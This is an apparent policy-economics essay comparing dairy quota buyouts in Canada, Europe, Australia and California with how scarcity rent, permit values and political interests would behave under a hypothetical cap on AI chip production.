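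In June 2025 Canada's Parliament passed Bill C-202, which forbids the foreign minister to agree in a trade treaty to raise the limits on low-tariff imports of dairy, poultry or eggs, or to cut tariffs on imports above those limits. The House of Commons approved it unanimously, as it had approved a motion supporting the quota system twenty years earlier. Canada can still abolish quotas by its own choice, but a government that wanted to give them up in a trade treaty would first have to win a public vote in Parliament to repeal the law.

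The United States put that commitment under pressure a year later. According to Smith's *What Trump wants from Canada* (2025), greater access to the dairy market had topped the list of American complaints against Canada. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend CUSMA for another sixteen years. Gowling WLG's *Section 338 tariffs take effect* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until at least July 2036, with annual reviews from 2027.

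President Trump also threatened 50% tariffs on a range of Canadian goods, partly on the ground that Canadian retailers could get permits to import European cheese but not American cheese. In early August, Prime Minister Carney said the government was "loyal" to the dairy system (The Canadian Press, *PM Carney says Ottawa is ‘loyal’ to supply management system*, 2026). Talks failed later that month, and on 22 August the tariffs took effect on about US$20 billion of exports. One of thirteen American demands was to "dismantle Canada dairy supply management entirely" (Zajkowski, *US tariffs on Canada take effect, retaliatory duties expected*, 2026).

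Gowling WLG attributes the breakdown to late disputes over car tariffs, cultural protections and Canada's freedom to make other trade agreements, so dairy was not the main reason. Canada had reportedly been willing to change how it administered dairy imports, which would have redistributed the importers' rents without changing the quotas. The two governments were talking again by 12 November (Thompson, 2026, *Canada, U.S. have spoken 'within the past few days'*).

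### What a Canadian buyout would cost

Estimates of the cost of ending the dairy quotas range from $200 million to $25 billion, mainly because economists disagree about what farmers should receive.

| Basis of the payment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Full market value of dairy quota | $25 billion |
| Accounting value of dairy, poultry and egg quota | $13 billion |
| Purchase price written off over ten years, allowing for family transfers | $3.6–4.7 billion |
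| Dairy quota bought since 2003, less the rent already collected | $2.9 billion |
| Van Kooten's estimate of the income farmers would lose | $0.2–1.9 billion |

The highest figure is the cost of the bond plan Crampton proposed on Offsetting Behaviour. To repay $25 billion over twenty years at 5% interest, the plan's temporary dairy tax would have to raise about $2 billion a year, or 24 cents per litre of Canada's 2016 production. In 2015, the gap between the farm price and the cost of producing one more litre was also about 24 cents. Consumers would therefore gain little until the bonds were repaid, unless open borders brought prices down further. Open borders probably would, since Canadian farm prices were almost double those in other countries, according to van Kooten.

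Crampton preferred a plan by William Robson and Colin Busby, if a government could get it through, but thought it "might be a brave government that tries it". They proposed auctioning new quota regularly for twenty years, until there was so much that the cap no longer restricted anyone. Existing holders' quota would lose its value, and the government would pay them no compensation. If the rent shrank evenly to nothing over the twenty years, quota that buyers had thought permanent would lose about 62% of its price as soon as they believed the announcement, at a 5% discount rate. Europe's farmers faced a similar decline, but Canadian farmers have far more to lose, and many count on selling their quota to pay for retirement.

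MEI proposed paying farmers the accounting value of their quota, which depends on what they originally paid, so the plan would help late buyers more than families who received their quota free. Using Ontario dairy accounts, it estimated this value at 38% of market value and applied the same figure to all dairy, poultry and egg quota. Farmers would receive $1.6 billion a year for ten years from a temporary tax on consumers. The plan also forecasts that the price of a two-litre carton of milk would fall from $4.93 to $2.31 as soon as the market opens, which is hard to believe. At the farm prices van Kooten reports, the milk in that carton cost less than $1.80, so even if farmers gave the milk away, the price would not fall that far unless processors and shops also cut their margins.

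The Conference Board of Canada, a research organization, also started from the original purchase price, but assumed that quota paid for itself within ten years. Its estimate is uncertain because much quota passes within families, and nobody knows how much of it heirs paid for and how much was a gift.

Van Kooten made a similar calculation for quota bought on exchanges since 2003. He subtracted the rent each buyer had already collected and assumed that buyers had expected a 20% return because they knew quotas might be abolished. That assumption does not fit recent buyers, such as those in Alberta in 2022, who feared abolition much less.

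Van Kooten considers the lowest range theoretically correct, because farmers who stay in business would keep part of what looks like quota rent. The principle is sound, but the figures look too low. In 2015 the farm price was about 88 cents a litre, and producing one more litre cost 63 cents. Van Kooten assumes that a 1% fall in price raises demand by about 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in price most likely raises supply by 1%. Under those assumptions, the price would fall by about 18 cents if farmers could produce without quotas. Farmers would lose nearly $1.5 billion a year, about six times the $249 million that van Kooten reports. If supply responded more strongly to price, the loss would be larger.

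The discount rate matters as much. The study uses 20% and 35%, in line with what Canadian farmers demanded in the early 1990s. At those rates, a loss of $1.5 billion a year has a present value of roughly $4 billion to $7 billion. At 8%, which fits recent quota prices better, the present value is about $18 billion. The calculation also leaves out imports, as van Kooten acknowledges. If foreign products pushed the farm price below 63 cents, farmers would lose more than their quota rent.

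Canada could still afford a buyout, since consumers would gain more than farmers lost. But it would cost much more than van Kooten concludes, and farmers would take a large loss if they accepted $2 billion.

### Why no buyout has passed

The costs and benefits of dairy price supports are about as unequal as Olson's theory requires. Van Kooten cites an estimate that the supports cost the average household $276 a year and bring the average dairy farm about $200,000.

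In 2017 Maxime Bernier ran for the leadership of the federal Conservative Party on a promise to abolish the system. Dairy farmers organized against him, and he lost to Andrew Scheer by less than two percentage points. Bernier won nearly half the vote while opposing the quotas, which suggests that the public was less attached to them than Crampton thought. But other politicians could also see that a small group had probably decided a close contest.

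Jerke argued that a trade agreement could make reform credible. If Canada promised its trading partners to lower tariffs on fixed dates, dairy farmers could not easily persuade a later government to cancel the cuts, and beef and grain exporters would support the promise because they would gain access to foreign markets. The Pacific agreement was supposed to provide that opportunity, but Canada conceded a small share of the market and compensated farmers for it. The 2025 law now prevents ministers from promising to lower dairy tariffs in trade negotiations.

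Crampton's tradable bonds would reassure farmers who doubted that the government would keep paying, but shoppers would still have to accept a new tax in exchange for a promise of cheaper milk. Keeping the quotas also does not strain Canada's public finances, whereas Europe had to pay to buy and store its surplus butter, so no budget crisis forces Canada to decide.

### California's surviving payment

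California's quota, which dates from 1969, limited how much milk each farm could sell on the better terms for drinking milk, but never how much it could produce. Since 1994, holders have instead received a fixed premium of about US$1.70 for every hundred pounds of milk their quota covers. The money, roughly US$150 million a year, came from the earnings of all the state's dairy farmers.

When California replaced its own milk pricing system with the federal one in 2018, the premium survived because farmers had already voted for a separate state plan to continue it. The plan collects a fee of just under 40 cents on every hundred pounds of milk and gives the money to quota holders. A farm gains if quota covers more than about 23% of its milk and loses if it covers less. Farms that expanded without buying quota therefore pay those that own a lot of it.

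Some of the farmers who were losing money began petitioning in 2019 to end the plan. A later proposed compromise would have stopped the payments in March 2025, giving holders a few more years of income. The voting rules favour holders. More than half of all eligible farmers must vote in a referendum, and those in favour must be either a majority of voters who produce at least 65% of the voters' milk, or at least 65% of voters who produce more than half of it.

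In this case the quota no longer limits supply, but it still has a capitalized value. Ending the premium would not put any more milk on the market, so consumers have almost no reason to support abolition. The dispute is entirely among farmers, many of whom paid for their quota, and everyone who would gain from abolition already has a vote. The trap therefore looks more like an ordinary dispute over an expensive asset than like Olson's contest between a small group and an inattentive public.

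### What separated the exits from the survivors

Europe kept to an end date for its milk quotas only after the rents had shrunk. The quotas had always had an expiry date, but ministers extended them whenever it approached. By 2008 lower support prices had reduced what most farmers stood to lose, and efficient producers in countries such as Ireland and the Netherlands wanted to expand. The yearly increases in the quotas then made them even less valuable, so farmers had less reason each year to demand another extension.

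Australia removed a larger rent in a single day. It could do so because Victoria was going to undercut the other states anyway, and because a levy on milk drinkers financed the payments to farmers. Farmers in New South Wales could have refused the money and kept their quotas if they had not faced competition from Victoria, and without the levy they would have had every reason to look for another way to keep Victorian milk out.

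Import barriers explain much of why Canada's quotas have lasted. Its tariffs hold farm prices far above those elsewhere, so every unit of quota still earns a large rent. The EU also kept high dairy tariffs when it abolished quotas, but they didn't prevent reform because EU prices had already moved closer to world levels. California's premium survived without a tariff on milk from other states because the state collected it directly from farmers.

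For Canada, the nearest equivalent to Europe's gradual quota increases would be a steady rise in imports. In 1992 James Vercammen and Andrew Schmitz showed that farmers forced to choose might accept more imports rather than lose their quotas, because it would take many concessions to use up their large rents. Canada had allowed three such increases by 2020, but the 2025 law forbids its foreign minister to agree to another.

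## Where scarcity value would settle under a cap on AI chips

No government limits how many AI chips manufacturers may make. American export controls restrict who can buy the most advanced ones, but they don't cap the total. A cap on chips would differ from the caps on taxis, tobacco and milk because it would raise the price of both the permits to make chips and the chips already in use, which wear out.

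Chips are scarce even without a cap. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, linked OpenAI's new prices to a shortage of computing power. One cause is the limited supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, which only two or three companies make. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that if memory supply could not grow, every 100,000 H200 chips that Nvidia made for China could delay about 75,000 of its newer B200s.

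Whoever controls the scarcest input can charge extra for it, so some scarcity rent probably goes to memory makers already. A cap above the number of chips that the memory supply allows would change nothing, and permits would be worthless. A cap well below that number would leave memory plants with spare capacity, and most of the rent would move from memory makers to permit holders.

### What each proposal would limit

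*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping very large training runs by controlling access to chips. One of its tools is a national production quota, modelled on the quotas for controlled drugs and on OPEC's quotas for oil.

These two models would send the rent to different parties. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets a yearly total for each tightly controlled drug and divides it among registered manufacturers. A chip quota of this kind would give the rent to chipmakers. OPEC's quotas belong to governments, and state companies pump much of the oil, so a large part of the higher price reaches national treasuries. Private companies make AI chips, so a government would need a tax or an auction to collect the rent.

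A free quota that an agency resets every year has no sale price. But if investors expect a chipmaker to keep receiving one, they will pay more for its shares, and the late buyers are then the people who buy those shares later. National quotas would also divide the rent between countries. Nvidia designs most AI chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a quota on manufacturing would favour Taiwan and a quota on designs would favour the United States. Buyers everywhere else would pay the higher price in both cases.

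The best-known proposal for tradable permits is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026. They recommend the scenario rather than predict it. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and put every chip in data centres that both can audit. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, countries would use tradable computing permits to hold growth to one doubling a year.

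In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a scheme in which governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots, auction the permits, let holders trade them freely, and pay out the revenue as a Citizen's Dividend. They compare this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and add that ownership of the chips and robots would remain concentrated.

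Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the dividend in the scenario starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032, or about $12 trillion a year for roughly 270 million adults. If the government earned $30,000 from each permit to make one chip, it would need to issue 400 million permits a year to raise that much. Robot permits would bring in part of the money, and the scenario assumes explosive economic growth, so these figures are a poor guide to what a cap would raise today.

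An auction gives the treasury the rent, provided that bidders compete, but it does not prevent the trap. If the permits are permanent, every holder is a late buyer from the first day, like the bidders at New York's taxi auctions. An auction also does not remove the windfall on chips already installed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that limits AI training and research rather than the number of chips the world may produce (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The draft forbids training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, somewhat fewer than developers used for several leading open models of 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. It also provides for locating existing chips,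 tracking new ones as factories make them, and monitoring how owners use them.

The draft does affect production in one way, by requiring any factory that inspectors cannot track to stop making AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, cites the draft for this rule. The survey also discusses halting all production of new chips, but only as a worst case that monitoring should make unlikely.

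Tracking chips creates no scarcity rent by itself, although closing some factories could create a little for the owners of the rest. A ban on large training runs would reduce the demand for chips, so chip owners could lose money when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If governments did stop all production, there would be no permits to hold, and any scarcity rent would go to the owners of existing chips until those chips wore out.

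A cap can also apply to the use of chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting how much computation AI companies perform, mainly to save energy and help smaller competitors. It describes how existing pollution markets give out free allowances. Under grandfathering, a company receives a fraction of its past use, so if the fraction is 0.9, a company that used 100 units before the cap receives 90. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on how much the company produces and how efficiently the regulator thinks it should be able to produce it. Grandfathering would give most of the rent to the heaviest past users, while benchmarking would favour efficient companies. In both cases some chips would stand idle, so the price of chips would fall instead of rising.

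| Design | Who gets the rent | Effect on owners of existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Free quotas for chipmakers | chipmakers' shareholders | gain |
| Auctioned, tradable permits (Plan A) | the treasury, then citizens | gain |
| Tracking and training limits (the treaty draft) | nobody, or the owners of approved factories | probably lose |
| A halt to all production | owners of existing chips | gain until the chips wear out |
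| Free allowances for computation | holders of the allowances | lose |

Much of the gain on existing chips would go to the shareholders of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These two developers and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to a May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

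Leases can move the gain from the cloud company that owns the chips to the developer that uses them. If a developer leased chips for five years at a fixed price before the cap, it would keep paying the old rate and get the scarcity rent. A developer that signed during the cap would have to keep paying the high rate after repeal, which would protect the cloud company from the fall in prices.

### Why a dominant seller could lose

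A chipmaker's view of a cap would depend on how much competition it faced. Suppose buyers want 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, but only about 3.5 million at $60,000, and suppose the government limits production to 3.5 million. The table shows yearly profits above a normal return for an industry of competing makers and for a single maker with lower costs.

| | Competing makers | One dominant maker |
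|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a chip | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit without a cap | none | $200 billion |
| Profit with free permits | $105 billion | $175 billion |
| Profit if permits cost $30,000 each | none | $70 billion |

Competition keeps the price at cost in the first case, so the makers can only gain from a rule that makes all of them produce less. They would like to restrict output themselves, but competition law forbids it and each would be tempted to cheat.

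The dominant maker already charges its most profitable price, which is $30,000 for this demand curve and these costs. Under the cap, it earns an extra $30,000 on each of the 3.5 million chips it still sells, a gain of $105 billion, but gives up $20,000 on each of the 6.5 million it no longer sells, a loss of $130 billion. The cap therefore leaves it $25 billion a year worse off, even with free permits.

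An auction could make a chipmaker pay much more for permits, but a sole maker would have no rival bidders and might get them cheaply. Letting cloud companies bid would add competition, since they could buy permits and pay the maker to produce the chips. The maker could still keep some of the rent by charging them a high price for production.

Nvidia is closer to the dominant maker than to the competing ones, but it has rivals, including AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China. If Nvidia expected these rivals to drive down its prices, it might welcome free quotas based on past sales, because they would preserve its market share. A company in Nvidia's position may also keep buyers loyal by charging less than they would be willing to pay. In that case, its favoured customers get part of the rent, because they can buy chips at the list price and lease them out at the scarcity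 price.

Larsen and Romeo Dean, who helped write Plan A, discussed on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity why popular AI shares might do worse than a broad index. Auctioned permits would make that more likely, at least for a dominant chip seller.

### A chip and a permit compared

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 without a cap and $60,000 with one, and loses a fifth of its original price each year over a five-year life. After three years, it is worth $24,000 under the cap and $12,000 without it. If the cap were lifted, the owner of a three-year-old chip would therefore lose a premium of $12,000, while the owner of a new one would lose $30,000.

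A permanent permit to make one chip a year earns $30,000 a year, the difference between the two prices. If the interest rate is 5% and buyers think the cap has a 5% chance of being repealed each year, the permit sells for $300,000. Its holder would lose ten times as much from repeal as the owner of a new chip, and 25 times as much as the owner of a three-year-old chip. After two more years under the cap, the older chip has no premium left to lose, while the permit is still worth $300,000.

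With 3.5 million new chips a year and a five-year life, owners would have 17.5 million chips in service, with an average remaining premium of about $15,000 each. Repeal would cost these owners roughly $260 billion and the permit holders $1.05 trillion, which is four-fifths of the combined loss. The transitional gains trap would therefore come mainly from the permits. If the government instead kept the permits and charged makers $30,000 for each chip, repeal would cost private owners only the $260 billion, although the treasury would lose its revenue.

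Tullock's late buyers would still appear quickly among chip owners. The people who owned chips when the cap began would make the transitional gain, but after five years every chip in service would have been bought at a price raised by the cap. New York's medallions took decades to change hands on that scale. Each late chip buyer would have paid for only five years of scarcity, though, and would already have used up part of it.

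The $30,000 price is realistic for an older chip. Bornstein and Bedi value an Nvidia H100, released in 2022, at $30,000, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* uses $40,000. Newer systems cost far more. Doubling prices would double every figure in the example without changing the comparison between chips and permits.

The five-year life is less certain. IFP found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. With a four-year life, a three-year-old chip would have only $7,500 of premium left. But older chips can still be used for less demanding work, and owners retire them only when they no longer earn enough to cover electricity and upkeep. A cap would raise rental prices, so owners would keep chips longer. Under a long-lasting cap, old chips might therefore hold more of the premium than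 this calculation implies.

### Whether the premium would last

A permit is worth $300,000 only if buyers expect the $30,000 annual premium to continue. The premium could even grow if Growiec and colleagues are right that, once AI can do all essential work, physical equipment such as chips and robots will become the main limit on economic growth and the share of income going to its owners will approach 100%. If the premium grew by 5% a year, the permit would be worth $600,000.

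Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that a fixed number of chips does not guarantee any rent, because rent also depends on demand. In one version of Song's model, people want only a certain amount of what AI produces. As technology improves, producers can supply that amount with fewer resources, and the rent on chips falls almost to zero. In the other version, the fixed number of chips sets a hard limit on output and people would always buy more. The rent then survives, and rises by more than a third in Song's simulation.

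Today's shortage suggests that a strict cap would create a large premium at first. It is much harder to predict whether the premium would last, because better software can do the same work with fewer chips, but cheaper AI can attract new uses. Chip permits could become almost worthless, as British milk quota did, if the cap were generous or demand levelled off.

Hardware outside the cap could also reduce the rent, as ride-hailing cars did for New York's taxi medallions. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one leading model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, so they are a poor substitute for AI chips in training. Running a small model on a laptop is much easier, so consumer devices could take some everyday work away from data centres. Plan A suggests extending the permit system to consumer hardware if production of that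 hardware seems likely to roughly double.

### Owners who also buy chips

A taxi driver who owns a medallion rarely needs another one, but cloud companies regularly buy new chips. Repealing the cap would reduce both the value of the chips they own and the cost of the chips they plan to buy.

Suppose a company has a million chips, evenly spread by age, and replaces 200,000 each year. Repeal cuts the value of its chips from $30 billion to $15 billion, but it also cuts the annual cost of replacements from $12 billion to $6 billion. If the company keeps all of that saving, it recovers its loss in two and a half years. If it has to pass half of the saving on to customers, it needs five years. If competition forces it to pass on all of the saving, it never recovers the loss.

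Competition from newcomers makes full recovery less likely. After repeal, a rival that owns no chips can buy a million new ones for $30 billion, half of what they would have cost under the cap, and rent them out profitably at prices that would not cover what the established company paid for its own. The established company's chips lose value, and it also loses its advantage over anyone who could not afford to enter before. It might therefore oppose repeal even if its own purchases would become much cheaper.

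Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives an idea of how large these purchases can be. OpenAI plans to run a data centre at PORTS-Pike, where each generation of equipment could include about 1.5 million Nvidia processors and cost $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per processor, including the equipment around it. Nvidia expects the site to support several upgrades over 20 years.

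If a cap doubled the cost, each generation would carry a premium of $150 billion to $200 billion. For an operator that replaced everything every five years, repeal just after the first purchase would wipe out one premium but save it three later ones. Repeal just after the fourth purchase would wipe out a premium with no later purchases at the site to offset it. A company that is still expanding therefore has more to gain from repeal than one that has finished.

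AI developers that rent their computing power have the clearest interest in lower chip prices. They own few chips and would pay less as soon as their leases ended. A developer with a large secure supply might still prefer the cap if it kept competitors from getting chips.

### How fast prices would fall

The losses above assume that the price of a chip drops to $30,000 on the day the cap ends. Prices would probably fall more slowly, because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and that no current alternative matches its scale or yield.

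In the example, scarcity earns a chip's owner a premium of $6,000 for each year of the chip's life. Suppose factories can't increase the supply of chips in the first year after repeal. The premium stays at $6,000 that year, falls to $4,000 in the second year and $2,000 in the third, and then disappears. The owner of a new chip collects $12,000 of the expected $30,000 and loses $18,000. The owner of a three-year-old chip collects $10,000 of the remaining $12,000 and loses $2,000. Owners of chips with less than a year left lose nothing.

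Slow expansion would not help permit holders in the same way. Once anyone may make chips, a permit is worthless, even if chips still sell for nearly $60,000. The scarcity rent on new chips would go to the companies with factory space, and to memory makers if memory again became the tightest bottleneck. A chipmaker that had reserved factory capacity could therefore recover part of what it lost on its permits, but an investor who had bought permits only to lease them out would recover nothing.

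The speed of the fall would depend on whether the cap had cut production or only frozen it. If factories had been forced to cut production, they might have idle machines and could increase output within months. If production had been frozen while demand grew, nobody would have had a reason to build more capacity, so output would rise more slowly. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes as part of the same system of controls, would slow expansion further.

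### Borrowing against chips and permits

Lenders already accept AI chips as collateral. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. Under a cap, lenders would also rely on the scarcity premium, because they would have to sell the chips to recover their money if a borrower defaulted.

Suppose a company buys a $60,000 chip with $12,000 of its own money and a $48,000 loan, which it repays in equal parts over five years. The table shows the chip's value after repeal if the price fell at once, and if it fell gradually as factories expanded.

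| Age of chip at repeal | Loan still owed | Value if price falls at once | Value if price falls gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $48,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| One year | $38,400 | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Three years | $19,200 | $12,000 | $22,000 |

If the price falls at once, the owner of a new chip loses the whole $12,000 and owes $18,000 more than the chip is worth. If it falls gradually, the shortfall is $6,000, and the owner of a three-year-old chip could sell it and repay the loan in full. If the borrower is a separate company that owns only the chips, as is often the case with loans secured on equipment, the lender bears the shortfall and would have as much reason as the owner to fear repeal.

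These debts would be less dangerous than New York's medallion loans in one respect, because chips wear out and lenders therefore want their money back within a few years. Each year's repayments would reduce what the borrower could lose. The danger would be greatest soon after the cap began. An owner whose $30,000 chip had just doubled in price could borrow $48,000 against it and spend the money, as many long-standing medallion owners did when prices rose.

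Permits would be much more like taxi medallions than chips are. A holder could borrow $240,000 against a $300,000 permit and pay only interest, because the permit would be meant to last forever. Whenever the cap was repealed, the holder would still owe the full $240,000, and the permit would be worthless. In this example, the lender would have five times as much money at risk as one that financed a new chip, and that amount would not shrink each year.

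Chip owners may soon be able to insure themselves against part of a fall in prices. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures contracts on computing power in May 2026, subject to regulators' approval. Each contract covers 730 hours (about a month) of one processor's use and settles against an index of rental prices. A cloud company that sold these contracts would receive money if rents fell, and its lenders could require it to sell them.

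The index would also make the scarcity rent easier to measure, as lease prices did for milk and fishing quotas. But if factories took a year to respond to repeal, rents would stay high during that year, and contracts covering only that year would pay nothing. Owners would need contracts for later years, and permit holders would need protection that never expired.

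## Whether a chip cap could outlast its safety rationale

In the example above, permit holders would lose about $1 trillion if the government lifted the cap, whether or not the cap still made anyone safer. The cap could lose its safety rationale in two ways. Governments might conclude that the danger has passed because researchers have learned to control very capable AI. Or the danger might remain, but the cap might no longer limit it because better software lets developers build the same system with far fewer chips.

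If the danger has passed, a government can lift the cap without making anyone less safe. If the danger remains but the cap has stopped working, lifting the cap would make chips cheaper, but the government would also need a tighter cap or a different rule. The old cap might still do some good, because running millions of copies of a dangerous model would take many chips even if training it took only a few.

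Deciding that the danger has passed would require judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their treaty's restrictions after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and once experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop the technology. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold or a test. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first, and each added purpose would give permit holders another reason to argue that it was too soon to lift the cap.

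### Algorithmic progress under a cap

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured a slower rate. They trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is a gain of 1.9 times a year.

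The table applies both rates to a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips to train when the cap begins.

| Years under the cap | Chips needed, efficiency up 1.9 times a year | Chips needed, efficiency up 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | about 8,000 | about 1,200 |
| 8 | about 600 | about 15 |

The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Developers could train this system on such a group after eight years at the faster rate, or after about fourteen at the slower rate.

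Small groups of chips may benefit less than the table implies. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 calculations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 calculations four times as efficient. If many techniques work this way, a cap that kept training runs small would stay effective for longer.

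A cap could also slow the research that produces these gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing power was used to develop 36 techniques behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of the techniques, and nine had required almost no computation. A production cap would restrict researchers less than an eight-chip limit, because anyone could still buy eight chips, for $480,000 instead of $240,000 in the earlier example.

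Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and companies' secret methods, so the real requirements were probably higher. The requirements are also growing, and if the trend continues, a typical new technique in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks limits around that level might slow progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives chips a larger role. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI quadruples a company's research labour and its experimental computing power also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. If a cap keeps computing power fixed, the same increase in labour makes progress only 2.1 times as fast. A strict cap might therefore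 gain a good deal of time, but algorithms would keep improving under it.

Recent models have needed less computation than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

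*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Plan A, for example, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments could monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 calculations. Nesov guessed that matching one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, would take about 10^26 even with the newest techniques. That is a hundred times the draft treaty's limit on training runs, but if efficiency tripled every year, the number needed would fall below the limit in a little over four years.

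Progress may also be speeding up. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predicted unseen computer code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so efficiency is not necessarily growing seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, this faster pace would not continue.

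### Who would defend an outdated cap

Reassuring evidence about AI safety would lower the price of permits. Suppose a convincing study raises the risk of abolition from 5% to 50% for the current year, after which it would return to 5% if the cap survived. The price of a permit would fall from $300,000 to about $171,000, and the holders of the 3.5 million permits would lose a total of $450 billion. They and their lenders would have a strong reason to pay for research into the remaining dangers, and little reason to pay for research that might show the cap was no longer needed.

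Outsiders would find it hard to settle the argument. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

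Showing that AI is no longer dangerous would be harder still, since years without a disaster do not prove that the next model is safe. Better outside access to AI companies would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But permit holders could defend a chip cap with a safety claim that is much harder to test than any argument taxi owners or dairy farmers could make for their own caps.

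The public might defend the cap too. If the government auctioned one-year permits and paid the revenue to citizens, no investor would own a lasting permit, but every citizen would receive money that depended on the cap. In the example, $105 billion a year would give each of 270 million American adults about $390. Repeal would save chip buyers at least as much as citizens lost, but the savings would go first to cloud companies and AI developers, while households would immediately notice the missing payment. With Plan A's projected dividend of $45,000 per adult, many people could come to rely on the money for rent or retirement. These defenders could be a majority of voters, unlike the small groups in Olson's theory.

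Governments may also want to protect their country's share of production. For example, a country might have 40% of the quota but be able to make only 20% of the world's chips in an open market. Under a cap of 3.5 million chips, it would make 1.4 million. After repeal, it would make 2 million out of 10 million, but it would lose half its share and $42 billion a year in scarcity rent. A government worried about its rivals might care more about the share than about the extra chips.

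### Pressure to end it

Chip buyers would be much better organized than taxi passengers or milk drinkers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a cap made computing power 50% more expensive, Anthropic would pay about $20 billion more a year at its current rate of use. One such company could afford to campaign against the cap on its own, as Uber did against taxi rules. It would have less reason to campaign if it had already bought enough permits for itself.

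Chip owners would have less reason than permit holders to defend the cap, because their chips wear out and repeal would make replacements cheaper.

Excluded firms and countries would want to start making chips themselves. In the example, anyone who could make a chip for $30,000 outside the cap could sell it for $60,000, so an unlicensed factory making 100,000 chips a year would earn $3 billion in extra profit. Such a factory would be hard to hide in a country that cooperated with inspectors, but a country outside the agreement could build one openly. The draft treaty would encourage it to try by denying it AI chips and the equipment to make them.

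Better software could weaken the cap's safety effect. It could also reduce the scarcity rent, which would leave permit holders with less to lose from repeal. But if cheaper AI created enough new demand for chips, permits could become most valuable just as the cap stopped limiting the danger. An outdated cap is therefore most likely to last if demand for chips stays strong, permits are permanent and few chips come from outside the system.

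### How the draft treaty could end

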